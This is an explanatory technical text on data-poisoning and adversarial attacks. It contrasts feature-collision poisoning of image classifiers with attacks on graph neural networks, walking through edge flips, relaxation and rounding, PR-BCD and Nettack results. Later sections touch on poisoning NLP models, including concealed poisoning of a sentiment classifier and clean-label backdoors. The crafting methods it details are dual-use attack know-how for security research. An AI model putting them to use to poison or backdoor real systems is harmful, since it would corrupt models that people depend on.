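A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Under a limit of 8/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as 8 levels, which leaves 17 choices. If we ignore values that would fall below 0 or above 255, the attacker can choose from

17^3,072 ≈ 10^3,780

images. Cora, with its 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an edge could join, and there are about 5 × 10^30 ways to change exactly five of them. That is still far too many to try one by one, but it is tiny compared with the number of images.

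The limit also allows a surprisingly long move. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 levels moves the image by

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

in L2 distance, further than changing a single value across its full range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score to show why such changes have a large effect. Let the score be w · x, where x has n values. The attacker may change each value by at most ε, and so raises it where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Every change then increases the score, and the total increase is

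ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing one value raises the score by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 raises it by about 0.96. The largest change to any single value is the same in both cases.

The increase is proportional to n only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger, and in practice they may shrink. If all the weights are equally large and the length of w stays fixed, m equals ‖w‖/√n and the increase is ε√n‖w‖, which still grows with n, but more slowly.

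The changes must also push the score in the same direction. If the attacker chose their signs at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change in the score would be εm√n for weights of equal size. With 3,072 values, that is about 55 times smaller than the coordinated change. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise is also a poor substitute for coordinated changes in training. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their altered digits. Training with random noise left the error rate at 86–90%, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

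By the same arithmetic, rounding matters little here. In the worst case, every rounding error takes half a level from an 8-level change, which reduces the attacker's effect by one sixteenth. If the errors are random, their typical total effect is less than 0.1% of the attacker's.

A deep network can be close enough to linear for the argument to be useful. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version for 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The score of the wrong class rose almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9.

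### More pixel values than features

A collision is harder than raising one score. Each feature responds to a different pattern of pixel changes, and a single altered image has to satisfy all of them. For a small change η to the base, the features are approximately

φ(b + η) ≈ φ(b) + J(b)η.

A collision therefore requires J(b)η = φ(t) − φ(b), which has one equation per feature and one unknown per pixel value. The small AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues attacked has 192 features, which gives 192 equations in 3,072 unknowns. If the equations are independent, they have infinitely many solutions, and the attacker can change the image in 2,880 independent directions without affecting the match. InceptionV3 gives 2,048 equations in 268,203 unknowns.

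This count makes a collision possible but does not guarantee one within the limit on pixel changes. If the poison must move 20 units in feature space and the pixel changes can have an L2 length of at most 1.74, the features must move by an average of at least 11.5 units per unit of pixel change. In Engstrom and colleagues' robustly trained network, small pixel changes moved the features too little to produce a close match.

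The attack requires a large move in feature space. On photographs, it can make that move through thousands of tiny changes or a few large ones, but the tiny changes are much harder to see. On a graph, a budget of five edges allows at most five changes, though each may have a large effect.

### A small change is not always invisible

The norm in the objective stands in for a person's judgement, and it can be wrong in both directions. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts, yet nobody would relabel it. Conversely, when Zhu and colleagues altered pictures of hooks to collide with a fish, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole animal. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created a Convex Polytope attack that kept every pixel value within 25.5/255 of the base and still turned an airplane into an extremely noisy image.

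The right limit also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of their full range, far more than the usual limit for photographs, and people could still read the digits. Each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so moderate shades of grey do not confuse a reader. An attacker can still use the values in between because image files can store them.

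Attackers can also use feature collision on inputs that people check by ear rather than by eye. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) uses it against speech classifiers. It alters recordings from one class so that their features match those of another class's recordings after the attacker has added a trigger to them. Listeners can then judge whether an altered recording still fits its label.

The change in the target's prediction does not depend on how the poison looks, as long as the poison keeps its label. However, a clean-label attack needs a way to tell whether a careful labeller would still agree with that label. A pixel norm is a convenient test for photographs, but nobody can check a large graph by eye.

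### The target stays where it is

The attacker computes φ(t) once, before making the poison, and then treats it as a constant. This is safe for images because a trained network normally processes each image separately.

If changing the poison also changed the target's features, the gradient would need a second term. Write J_p for the rate at which the poison's features respond to the change, and J_t for the rate at which the target's features respond. The gradient would be

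2(J_p − J_t)ᵀ(φ(p) − φ(t)).

Feature collision on images changes a poison image until its features are close to those of a target image, which stay fixed. On a graph, changing the poison node can also move the target's features, because the network mixes them with those of nearby nodes. The attacker could still compute the distance between the two sets of features and reduce it, but a change that moves both by the same amount in the same direction would not help. A fixed target is therefore convenient but not necessary, since the attack only needs the two sets of features to end up close together.

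### The extractor can change without any discreteness

When the victim trains only a final layer, the feature extractor φ is fixed by design. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which studies how to find poisoned labels, explains that a user of the public image network DINOv2 chooses the network before seeing the data, and the training set's labels never affect it. Xu and colleagues describe a fixed feature extractor as a simplification of the true two-level problem, in which the poison can change the whole model.

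The attack can survive some change in φ. Let φ₀ be the extractor the attacker used and φ₁ the one the victim ends up with after fine-tuning it. If D(x) = φ₁(x) − φ₀(x) is how far training moves an image in feature space, then

φ₁(p) − φ₁(t) = [φ₀(p) − φ₀(t)] + [D(p) − D(t)].

In feature space, the gap between the poison and the target after training depends on the gap the attacker left and the difference between their movements during training. If the attacker left a gap of 1 unit and training moves both images 30 units in the same direction, the gap is still 1 unit. But if the target stays still and the poison moves 30 units back towards its own class, the final gap is at least 29 units. The attack therefore depends more on the poison and the target moving together than on the feature extractor φ staying fixed.

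Ordinary training tends to separate them, which is why Shafahi and colleagues added the overlay.

On the common CIFAR-10 benchmark, feature collision did far better against a frozen network than against victims that trained from scratch. The pixels were equally fine-grained in both tests, so discreteness does not explain any of the difference. The frozen extractor may not explain all of it, because the amount of training data and the network designs also differed.

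Bullseye Polytope has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues used it against a VGG-13 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attack never succeeded on the images that clean networks classify most reliably, but it succeeded 66–69% of the time on those they classify least reliably. Clean networks often mislabel the latter images anyway, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

A graph attack can face the same problem, because the victim normally trains on the altered graph. Even if edges could take any value between 0 and 1, training could still separate a poison from its target. A two-layer GCN is much shallower than a ResNet-18 and may be less able to separate them, so the image results do not show how often this would happen on graphs.

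### The assumptions on images and graphs

Zügner and colleagues list discrete data, the lack of a visual check and retraining among the challenges of attacking graphs. They see the links between nodes as an opportunity, because an attacker can change the prediction for one node by altering another. But these links also break the assumption that the target's features stay fixed. In the table, edges have no weights, and the victim trains a two-layer GCN on the altered graph.

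| Assumption | Does the attack need it? | Images | Edges | Binary node features | Continuous node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features are differentiable in the input | No, but gradients save computation | Yes | Only if the attacker temporarily allows fractional edges | Only if the attacker temporarily allows fractional values | Yes |
| Small steps lead to valid inputs | No | Nearly, with 256 levels | No | No | Yes, within the allowed range |
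| Many tiny changes add up to a large move | It needs the large move, but not the tiny changes | Yes | No, only whole changes are possible | No, only whole changes are possible | Yes, if the attacker can change enough values |
| A small norm means an unchanged label | Only as a check that the attack is clean-label | Usually, at 8/255 | Nobody can check by eye | Nobody can check by eye | Nobody can check by eye |
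| The target's features stay fixed | No, but the final gap must be small | Yes | Only if the target is more than two steps from the change | Only if the target is more than two steps from the change | Only if the target is more than two steps from the change |
| The feature extractor is fixed or predictable | It needs the poison and target to stay close after training | Yes if frozen, often no if retrained | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

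## Why can an edge or a binary feature not be nudged like a pixel?

An image collision relies on thousands of small pixel changes, but an attacker cannot change an edge slightly. Every entry of the adjacency matrix A is 0 or 1, so the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. The same applies to binary node features, such as whether a word occurs in a paper. The poison can therefore reach only certain points in feature space, and the gradient is less reliable for finding them because it describes the effect of very small steps.

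### How many options there are

Cora-ML, the version of the citation graph on which Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Suppose an attacker may change five links of one paper. For each of the other 2,809 papers, the attacker can remove the link if there is one and add a link if there is none. The number of ways to choose five changes is

(2,809 × 2,808 × 2,807 × 2,806 × 2,805)/(5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1.45 × 10^15.

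A computer that tested a million of these options per second would need about 46 years to try them all. An attacker who wants to damage the whole graph might change 5% of its links, which is 399 here. The number of options then has more than 1,700 digits.

An image attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, but on a graph the smallest allowed change is adding or removing a whole edge. The number of possible changes is not an obstacle by itself. A small colour image has about 10^3,780 under the usual 8/255 limit, and the gradient lets the attacker search them without listing each one.

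A greedy search avoids the full search by testing each change individually, keeping the best one and repeating. For five changes at one paper, this takes only 14,035 tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes leaving out candidates too far from the target to affect its prediction, which shortens the list when the attack could involve edges anywhere in the graph. But greedy search can miss changes that help only in combination.

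### Three-sevenths of an edge

A small example shows what the attacker loses without fractional edges. Suppose each node has one feature, and the network averages it over the node and its neighbours. The poison and its two neighbours have a mean of 0.2, so their features sum to 0.6. The target's value is 0.3, and the attacker can link the poison to one other node, whose feature is 1. If this edge could have any weight w between 0 and 1, the poison's value would be

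f(w) = (0.6 + w)/(3 + w).

Setting f(w) to 0.3 gives 0.7w = 0.3, so w = 3/7. The attacker would need three-sevenths of an edge:

| Edge weight | Poison's value | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edge) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3/7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (full edge) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An exact collision requires an edge weight of about 3/7, but in an unweighted graph the attacker can only add the whole edge or leave it out. Adding it overshoots the target by as much as the original graph falls short. Some graphs do have weighted edges, for instance to record how often two people phone each other, and there the attacker might be able to set the weight close to 3/7.

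The attack can still work with a miss of 0.1. As with images, the target only has to be closer to the poison than the decision boundary is. If the poison is at 0.4 and the target at 0.3, the target gets the poison's label when the boundary is at 0.25, but not when it is at 0.35.

More candidate edges give the attacker more values to choose from. Suppose the poison can also link to a node whose feature is 0. With both new edges, the poison's value is 1.6/5 = 0.32, which is only 0.02 from the target. Neither edge helps by itself, because the first leaves the distance at 0.1 and the second increases it to 0.15. A greedy search that accepts only improvements would stop before it found the pair.

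A higher degree also makes the steps smaller. If a node and its neighbours number n and have mean m, a new neighbour with feature x shifts the mean by

(x − m)/(n + 1).

With n = 3, m = 0.2 and x = 1, the shift is 0.2. With n = 30, it is about 0.026. Using four such edges from the attacker's budget then brings the poison to 10/34, or about 0.294, which is within 0.006 of the target.

Real networks have more than one feature, and an attacker must match all of them with the same few edges. A typical small GCN has 16 features per node. If the 1.45 × 10^15 options above were spread evenly over a 16-dimensional box, each feature would have about nine levels, since 9^16 is about 1.9 × 10^15. With one edge instead of five, each would have fewer than two. The same calculation for a small colour image and the 192 features of Shafahi and colleagues' AlexNet gives about 5 × 10^19 levels per feature.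 These figures are rough because the reachable points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others, but they suggest that an attacker with five edges can often get near a target but will rarely match it closely.

### Why the gradient misjudges a flip

The formula for a GCN accepts fractional edges even though the graph has none, so an attacker can still compute a gradient for each entry of A. In the example, the slope is

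f′(w) = 2.4/(3 + w)².

The slope is 0.267 at w = 0, so extrapolating from it gives an increase of 0.267 in the poison's value for a full edge. The true increase is 0.2, because the slope falls to 0.15 as w rises to 1. It falls because the new neighbour adds to the number of nodes in the average as well as to the sum.

The error is more serious for the squared distance from the target, which the attacker wants to minimise. It starts at 0.01, and its gradient at w = 0 is about −0.053. Extrapolating linearly to a full edge gives a negative squared distance, which is impossible, whereas actually adding the edge leaves the squared distance unchanged. If the target's value were 0.28 instead of 0.3, the edge would increase the distance from 0.08 to 0.12, but the gradient at w = 0 would still point towards adding it.

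Zügner and colleagues found errors of both kinds on a real graph. They plotted the gradient for entries of A against the actual change in loss after flipping them. The two often disagreed, and in two of their examples even the signs did not match. They gave this as the reason why Nettack, which computes the exact effect of each change on a simplified network, did better than an attack that followed gradients. The table shows the percentage of target nodes that a GCN still classified correctly after training on the altered graph:

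| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

On Cora-ML and Citeseer, another citation graph, the errors hardly mattered. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, the gradient attack did slightly worse than adding links at random. Misleading gradients can therefore weaken an attack, but how much depends on the graph.

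In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trace part of the error to assuming that the gradient stays constant while an edge goes from 0 to 1. They instead average the gradient at several values along the way. In the example, averaging the slope at w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives 0.194, much closer to the true 0.2 than the original prediction of 0.267. Doing this for every pair of nodes would take too long, so they first use the ordinary gradient to shortlist pairs.

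If the network's weights stay fixed, a perfect average of this kind equals the actual change in loss, which the attacker could also find by flipping the edge and running the network once. The averaging can still save time because Liu, Luo and colleagues process many candidate edges in one batch.

They also found that the gradient for an edge depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. When they retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph, the gradient averaged about 0.007 for the more damaging of two edges and 0.004 for the other, but the ranges overlapped, so a single training run could rank the less damaging edge higher. To reduce this noise, the attack carries part of the gradient from earlier steps into the next. This second source of error is unrelated to discreteness, and an attacker who relies on a surrogate for images faces it too.

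### Relaxing and rounding

An attacker can let the edges take fractional values during the search and round them only at the end, which is called relaxation. Zügner and Günnemann had avoided fractional updates because they would fill the whole matrix with small values, so their attack, Metattack, uses gradients only to rank the possible flips. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that the fractional approach works on small graphs. They give every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, where 1 means "flip this entry of A". The attack then has three steps:

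1. **Gradient step:** change all the values of s in the direction that reduces the attack loss.
2. **Projection:** if the values add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount from each of them and clip the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the total equals the budget.
3. **Rounding:** after about 200 repetitions of the first two steps, treat each value as the probability of a flip. Draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

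For example, suppose the budget is one flip and three candidates have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after a gradient step. These add up to 1.8, so the projection subtracts 0.267 from each, leaving about 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. The total is now 1, but a random draw can still select two or three flips, so the last step has to discard draws that exceed the budget.

Xu, Chen and colleagues changed 5% of the edges in Cora and Citeseer and measured how many test nodes a fixed GCN misclassified:

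| Attack on a fixed GCN | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Greedy flips | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Relaxation and rounding | 28.0% | 36.0% |

The relaxed attack did better than the greedy one on both graphs. One advantage is that it can lower the value of an edge that looked promising earlier, whereas a greedy attack keeps the flips it has made.

These results come from evasion attacks, in which the network is not retrained. Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that trains the network for 20 steps before each update to the edges. After retraining, the error rate was 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% for Metattack. They caution that the retraining may have left the network with poor weights, which would make the attacks look stronger than they were.

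### What rounding costs

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, also compared greedy flips with relaxation. On Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN had an accuracy of 82.7%. After each attack had changed edges equal to 10% of those in the graph, the accuracy was:

| Attack loss | Greedy flips | Relaxation and rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 73.6% | 72.0% |
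| A loss that focuses on nodes near the boundary | 65.3% | 66.2% |

The choice of loss mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Cross-entropy wastes much of the budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. The relaxed attack did better with one loss and worse with the other, by less than two percentage points each time, so any harm from rounding did not leave it far behind a method that uses whole edges throughout. Comparing the attack loss before and after rounding would measure that harm directly, and Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this relaxation error.

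These attacks try to cause wrong predictions, so rounding should hurt them less than it hurts a collision. If every flip changed the attack loss by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips, the best fractional solution would use the budget on whole flips, starting with the most damaging, and there would be nothing to round. Real losses are not so simple, but pushing a node further past a decision boundary than necessary does not harm the attack. A collision requires a particular value, so overshooting is as bad as falling short.

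In the earlier example, the best fractional edge has a weight of 3/7. Random rounding adds the edge in three draws out of seven on average, but the poison misses the target by 0.1 whether or not the edge is added. Drawing 20 times instead of once cannot help, because there are only two possible results.

With more candidates, the fractional solution is more useful as a shortlist. If the attacker keeps the 20 edges with the highest values, there are only 21,700 ways to flip five or fewer of them, and the attacker can compute the true feature distance for each on a fixed network. This tests combinations directly instead of rounding blindly, but it does not guarantee a close collision, since the right combination may include an edge outside the shortlist.

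### Large graphs and less convenient networks

Relaxation takes a lot of memory because every pair of nodes needs its own value and gradient. On PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 papers, such an attack takes about 20 GB. The largest graph that Geisler and colleagues studied has 111 million papers. Its full adjacency matrix would take about 49 petabytes, although a list of its existing edges needs only 32 GB.

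Geisler and colleagues' solution, PR-BCD, searches a random block of node pairs at a time. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs whose values are above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block has values above zero, it keeps only the half of the block with the highest values. Memory use depends on block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. With a network designed for large graphs, they could attack single nodes in the 111-million-node graph using 11 GB of memory. They estimate conventional methods would have needed about an exabyte, roughly 100 million times as much.

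The search needs to examine only some of the pairs. On a graph of about 169,000 papers, which has about 14 billion pairs, Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 3 million pairs and resampled them over 400 rounds. Even 400 completely new blocks would cover only about 8% of the pairs. Geisler and colleagues found that small blocks work about as well as the full matrix on small graphs. Block size matters more on larger graphs, though a longer search can make up for a smaller block.

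Results from PR-BCD also counter part of the case against gradients. On Cora-ML, it was slightly stronger than Nettack in attacks on single nodes. Geisler and colleagues attribute this to Nettack's use of a simplified network, whereas PR-BCD takes gradients through the network it attacks. When changes were limited to half the target's number of links, PR-BCD succeeded in 65% of attacks on a fixed GCN and 79% when a GCN was trained on the same altered graphs. Flips chosen by relaxation can therefore still work after retraining, even though the search did not account for it.

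Accounting for retraining is harder. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) points out that gradient-based poisoning has to unroll the training, and suggests simulating only a few training steps on large graphs. Huang and colleagues had made a similar compromise on images by simulating two steps.

All of this requires a network that gives sensible results for fractional edges. A GCN does, because it only multiplies and adds the entries of A and divides by the square roots of the degrees. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) studies newer networks that do not. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned list of numbers for each possible degree, and it has no entry for a node with 3.4 neighbours. The paper blends the entries for the two nearest degrees, so this node gets 60% of the entry for 3 and 40% of the entry for 4.

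Graphormer also uses the shortest path between two nodes, which can change abruptly when an edge appears. Foth and colleagues give a fractional edge of weight w a length of 1/w. An edge of weight 0.1 then has length 10 and creates a shortcut only between nodes that were more than ten steps apart. They require such replacements to match the original network on every graph without fractional edges, to change continuously between those graphs, and to add little computation. With these replacements, attacks that added nodes to graphs of how news stories spread could halve a network's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. Gradient attacks are therefore still possible on networks with discrete components, but they require extra work for each type of network.

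### Flipping words

Binary node features are just as discrete as edges, but the gradient can be much more accurate for them. Nettack's simplified network leaves out the non-linear function between the two layers. If the attacker adds word i to paper u, the target's score for class c, minus its score for its current class c′, changes by exactly

[Â²]_tu (W_ic − W_ic′).

The first factor is the weight of paper u in the target's two-step average. The second is the difference between the word's weights for the two classes. Their product is also the gradient, so the gradient predicts the effect of a whole flip exactly. Adding a word does not change the number of neighbours, whereas adding an edge changes both the sum and the number of nodes in the average. The gradient error on edges therefore comes from how the network uses A, not simply from the size of the jump. In an ordinary GCN, the prediction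 for a word is exact as long as the flip does not push any hidden value across zero, where the non-linear function changes behaviour.

Even with exact predictions, the attacker still has to find the right combination of words to flip. Suppose the poison must move by 0.1 in one feature, and three available flips would move it by 0.25, 0.15 and −0.05. The best single flip misses by 0.05, but the second and third together move it by exactly 0.1. With many features and hundreds of words, this is a version of the subset-sum problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. The attacker may only need a combination that brings the poison close enough.

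There are about 5 × 10^13 ways to choose which five of Cora's 1,433 words to flip. Five flips move a paper's raw features far enough, by √5 ≈ 2.24 in L2 distance, compared with at most 1.74 for a small colour image under an 8/255 limit. But the image attacker can divide that distance among 3,072 pixel values in almost any proportion. Five flips change only five features, all by the same amount, so the attacker has much less control over the direction. The network also averages a paper's words with those of its neighbours, which reduces the effect of the flips. In Zügner and colleagues' tests, changes to edges had more effect than changes to words. Combining the two had the most effect and needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification.

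### Choosing one category out of several

Some features are categories, such as the type of atom in a molecule. Networks usually store them as one-hot vectors, in which the entry for the right category is 1 and the others are 0. Changing carbon to nitrogen means changing two entries together, because each atom has exactly one type.

*GRAPHCLOAK* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to handle such features. The method is meant to let people who publish graphs alter them so that a classifier trained on them performs badly on clean data. It first ignores the categories and takes ordinary gradient steps, which produce vectors such as (0.9, 0.1, −0.1). It then applies a softmax function, which gives category i a probability proportional to e^(T·x_i), and draws one category at random using these probabilities. A higher T makes the category with the largest entry more likely to be drawn.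 The process stops when it has changed as many features as the budget allows.

Drawing categories at random can lose much of the gradient's information. Liu, Fan and colleagues used four steps of 0.025 and T = 5. An entry can therefore move by at most 0.1 in one round, so the gap between a new category whose entry is raised and one whose entry is lowered is at most 0.2. The first is then at most e^(5 × 0.2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the second. With three categories and the vector above, the original category still has a probability of about 98%. Such a small bias may be enough for an attack that spreads many of them over thousands of graphs, but a collision needs particular changes to one poison, so the attacker would have to draw many times and compare the results.

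The results varied greatly between datasets. On COLLAB, a set of 5,000 collaboration networks, altering the features reduced one classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 30.1%. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, a GCN's accuracy stayed at 83.3%. Liu, Fan and colleagues suggest that node features matter more in dense social networks. The budget may be another reason, since it allows at most one change for every ten edges. A MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms and roughly as many bonds, so the method can change only one or two of its features.

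### Continuous features and the problem of text

If node features are real numbers, the attacker can use the image method. *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph from short text passages. It uses BERT, a language model, to turn each passage into 768 numbers, and links passages with similar numbers. The attack leaves the edges alone and changes the numbers of the nodes with the most links, using the same kind of gradient steps and limits as attacks on images.

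Before the attack, a GCN classified more than 90% of the test passages correctly. Accuracy fell to 83.3% when the whole change to a node had an L2 length of at most 0.1, and to 30.3% when each number could change by up to 0.1. The second limit allows an L2 length of up to 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8, because many small changes add up, as they do on images. The results for Cora are less reliable, because Xu, Lanier and colleagues report two accuracies, 1.0% and 76.1%, under the same L2 limit.

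These were evasion attacks without collisions, but a collision also looks feasible. The last hidden layer of this GCN has 32 features, so an attacker would have to satisfy 32 equations with 768 adjustable numbers to match another node, without changing any edges. Continuous features therefore remove the problem of coarse steps, but the victim may still retrain the network.

An attacker who posts a comment or a paper usually controls the words but not the vector that BERT computes from them. After finding a vector that would produce a collision, the attacker still has to find a text whose BERT vector is close to it. Such a text may not exist. If it does, it may be nonsense, or it may be about the target's subject instead of the base's, in which case a careful labeller would no longer give it the base label. Xu, Lanier and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the vectors directly. That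 is realistic only if the attacker can tamper with the vectors, for instance in a dataset that distributes them ready-made.

A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 3.5 × 10^89 sequences of 20 words, though very few make sense. An attacker can narrow the search by representing each word as a vector and estimating the change in loss from replacing vector e with e′ as (e′ − e) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. Like the gradient of an edge, this estimate can be inaccurate because it uses the slope at the starting point to predict the effect of a large jump. The attacker can test the most promising replacements on the real model before choosing one.

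Researchers have used discrete searches of this kind to poison other types of data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used gradients to choose replacement words for their poisons. With 50 poisons, none containing the name James Bond, they made a sentiment classifier frequently label texts that mention him as positive. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, altered harmless programs so that a detector trained on them would later accept malware with the same pattern of features. They chose the features and their values using methods that estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Because an arbitrary change can stop a program from working, they built tools for their practical attacks that make only safe changes. Neither attack creates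 a feature collision, but both produce working poisons from data that an attacker cannot change in arbitrarily small steps.

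## Why does changing one node also change the node it should collide with?

Adding an edge to the poison node can change how a graph neural network represents the target node as well as the poison, because the network mixes the features of linked nodes. The attacker would face this problem even if edges could take fractional values.

Let h_v(A, X) be the representation of node v, the counterpart of an image's φ(x). For a poison node p and a target node t, the collision objective is:

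minimise ‖h_p(A′, X′) − h_t(A′, X′)‖.

A′ and X′ are the altered edges and features, which the attacker chooses within a budget. The poison node keeps its label. In the image version, the second term is the constant φ(t). In the graph version, both terms depend on A′ and X′, so the attacker can reduce the distance by changing either node's representation.

### Four nodes and one new edge

Suppose each node has one feature, and each layer of the network averages it over the node and its neighbours. The target t has the value 0.9, and its only neighbour, u, has 0.7. The poison p has the value 0.1, and its only neighbour, v, has 0.3. After one layer, the target is at (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 and the poison at (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, which is a gap of 0.6. The attacker can add one edge:

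| Graph | Target, one layer | Poison, one layer | Gap | Target, two layers | Poison, two layers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| p joined to t | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| p joined to u | 0.8 | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.683 | 0.378 | 0.306 |

Adding an edge between the poison node p and the target node t brings p's value of 0.1 into t's average and t's value of 0.9 into p's. The gap between the two nodes after one layer falls by 0.467, and half of that reduction comes from the change in t.

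Joining p to u leaves the target's value unchanged after one layer, because the target still has the same neighbours. But u's first-layer value falls from 0.8 to 0.567, and the second layer averages this into the target's value, which becomes (0.8 + 0.567)/2 = 0.683. About 40% of the reduction in the two-layer gap comes from this change in the target.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the attack will work as it does on images, where the poison ends up among images of the target's class. When p joins t, the two nodes meet in the middle instead. Suppose low values belong to the base class. The result after one layer then depends on where the boundary would be without the poison's label:

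| Boundary | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | The target, at 0.567, is already on the base side. The new edge alone has changed its prediction. |
| 0.5 | Both nodes are on their original sides. The classifier already fits the poison's label, so training has little reason to move the boundary. |
| 0.4 | The poison, at 0.433, is on the target's side. Training has to move the boundary to fit the poison, and the target changes class if the boundary ends up above 0.567. |

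Only the last case is feature collision in the original sense. The first is a direct attack on the target's neighbourhood, which Nettack carries out very successfully without collision. A researcher could tell the two apart by training the victim model on the same altered graph with and without the poison's label. If the target is misclassified both times, the collision was unnecessary.

### Keeping the target still

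The attacker can avoid changing the target's representation by modifying only distant parts of the graph. In a two-layer network that takes plain averages, a new edge affects the target only if one end is the target or one of its neighbours. In a GCN, a new edge can also affect the target if one end is two steps away, because the weight given to a node's features depends on how many edges the node has.

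This still leaves many possible edits. Papers in Cora-ML have about 5.7 links on average. If every paper had that many, at most about 32 of the 2,810 papers would be within two steps of the target. Some papers have far more links, so the true number is often higher.

Suppose the attacker links p to k distant nodes that all have the target's value of 0.9. After one layer, the poison is at

(0.4 + 0.9k)/(2 + k),

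and the target stays at 0.8. One such link brings the poison to 0.433, leaving a gap of 0.367. Four links reduce the gap to 0.133, the same as a single link to the target, and an exact match takes twelve. But the poison is now at 0.667 or higher instead of 0.433, so it is more likely to be on the target's side of the boundary, where its label can have an effect.

A moving target therefore does not prevent a collision in principle, but holding it fixed uses more of the budget. The objective as written does not penalise moving the target, so optimisation will often link the two nodes directly, which uses less of the budget. An attacker who wants a true collision can forbid edits near the target or add a penalty for moving it, such as γ‖h_t(A′, X′) − h_t(A, X)‖².

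### Training with the target in the graph

In transductive learning, the victim normally trains on the poisoned graph itself, with the target in it. The attacker therefore has no frozen feature extractor to aim at. Zügner and Günnemann use the chain rule to separate the two effects of a change in the graph G on the attack loss. If f is the network's output and θ its trained weights, then

∇_G L_attack = ∇_f L_attack · [∇_G f + ∇_θ f · ∇_G θ].

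The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the altered graph on the prediction. The second is its effect through the weights the network learns from it. When an attacker poisons images, the first term is zero because the target image does not change, but on a graph both terms can matter. An attacker who computes a collision with fixed weights ignores the second term, so training may separate the two nodes again, as it does when a victim retrains all the layers of an image network.

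The target can also influence the training of the model that will classify it. It has no label, so it has no term of its own in the ordinary training loss, but its features form part of the representation of any labelled node within two steps and so affect the weights.

Some victims also use self-training, which Gosch and colleagues describe. A first model predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on these predictions as well as the true labels, so the target now has a training label too. If the first model learned from a clean graph, the target's predicted label is probably correct and will counteract the poison. If it learned from the poisoned graph and the attack succeeded, the second model will train on the attacker's label for the target.

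Earlier researchers had reported that adversarial training protected graph networks from test-time attacks. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the self-training combined with it, in which a network is trained on guessed labels. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the networks less robust. The guessed labels came from the clean graph, which a victim of poisoning may never have had.

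### Separate graphs and later arrivals

The coupling disappears in graph classification, where each example is a separate graph. If the network's weights are fixed, changing a bond in one molecule doesn't change another molecule's representation, so the target's representation stays fixed, as it does with images. But the edits are still discrete, and the victim may still retrain the network.

Inductive node classification removes part of the coupling. In the usual set-up, which *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) describes, the training graph excludes the test nodes and their edges, so the target cannot influence training. But if the target later links to nodes near the altered ones, its representation will still depend on the attacker's changes. The attacker may also not know in advance which links the target will have.

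*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) studies clean-label backdoors in this setting. The attacker attaches small groups of trigger nodes to correctly labelled training nodes, and later attaches similar groups to the test nodes. On PubMed, four earlier methods succeeded in 22–71% of attacks with 100 poisoned nodes. Using 300 raised their success rates by less than one percentage point.

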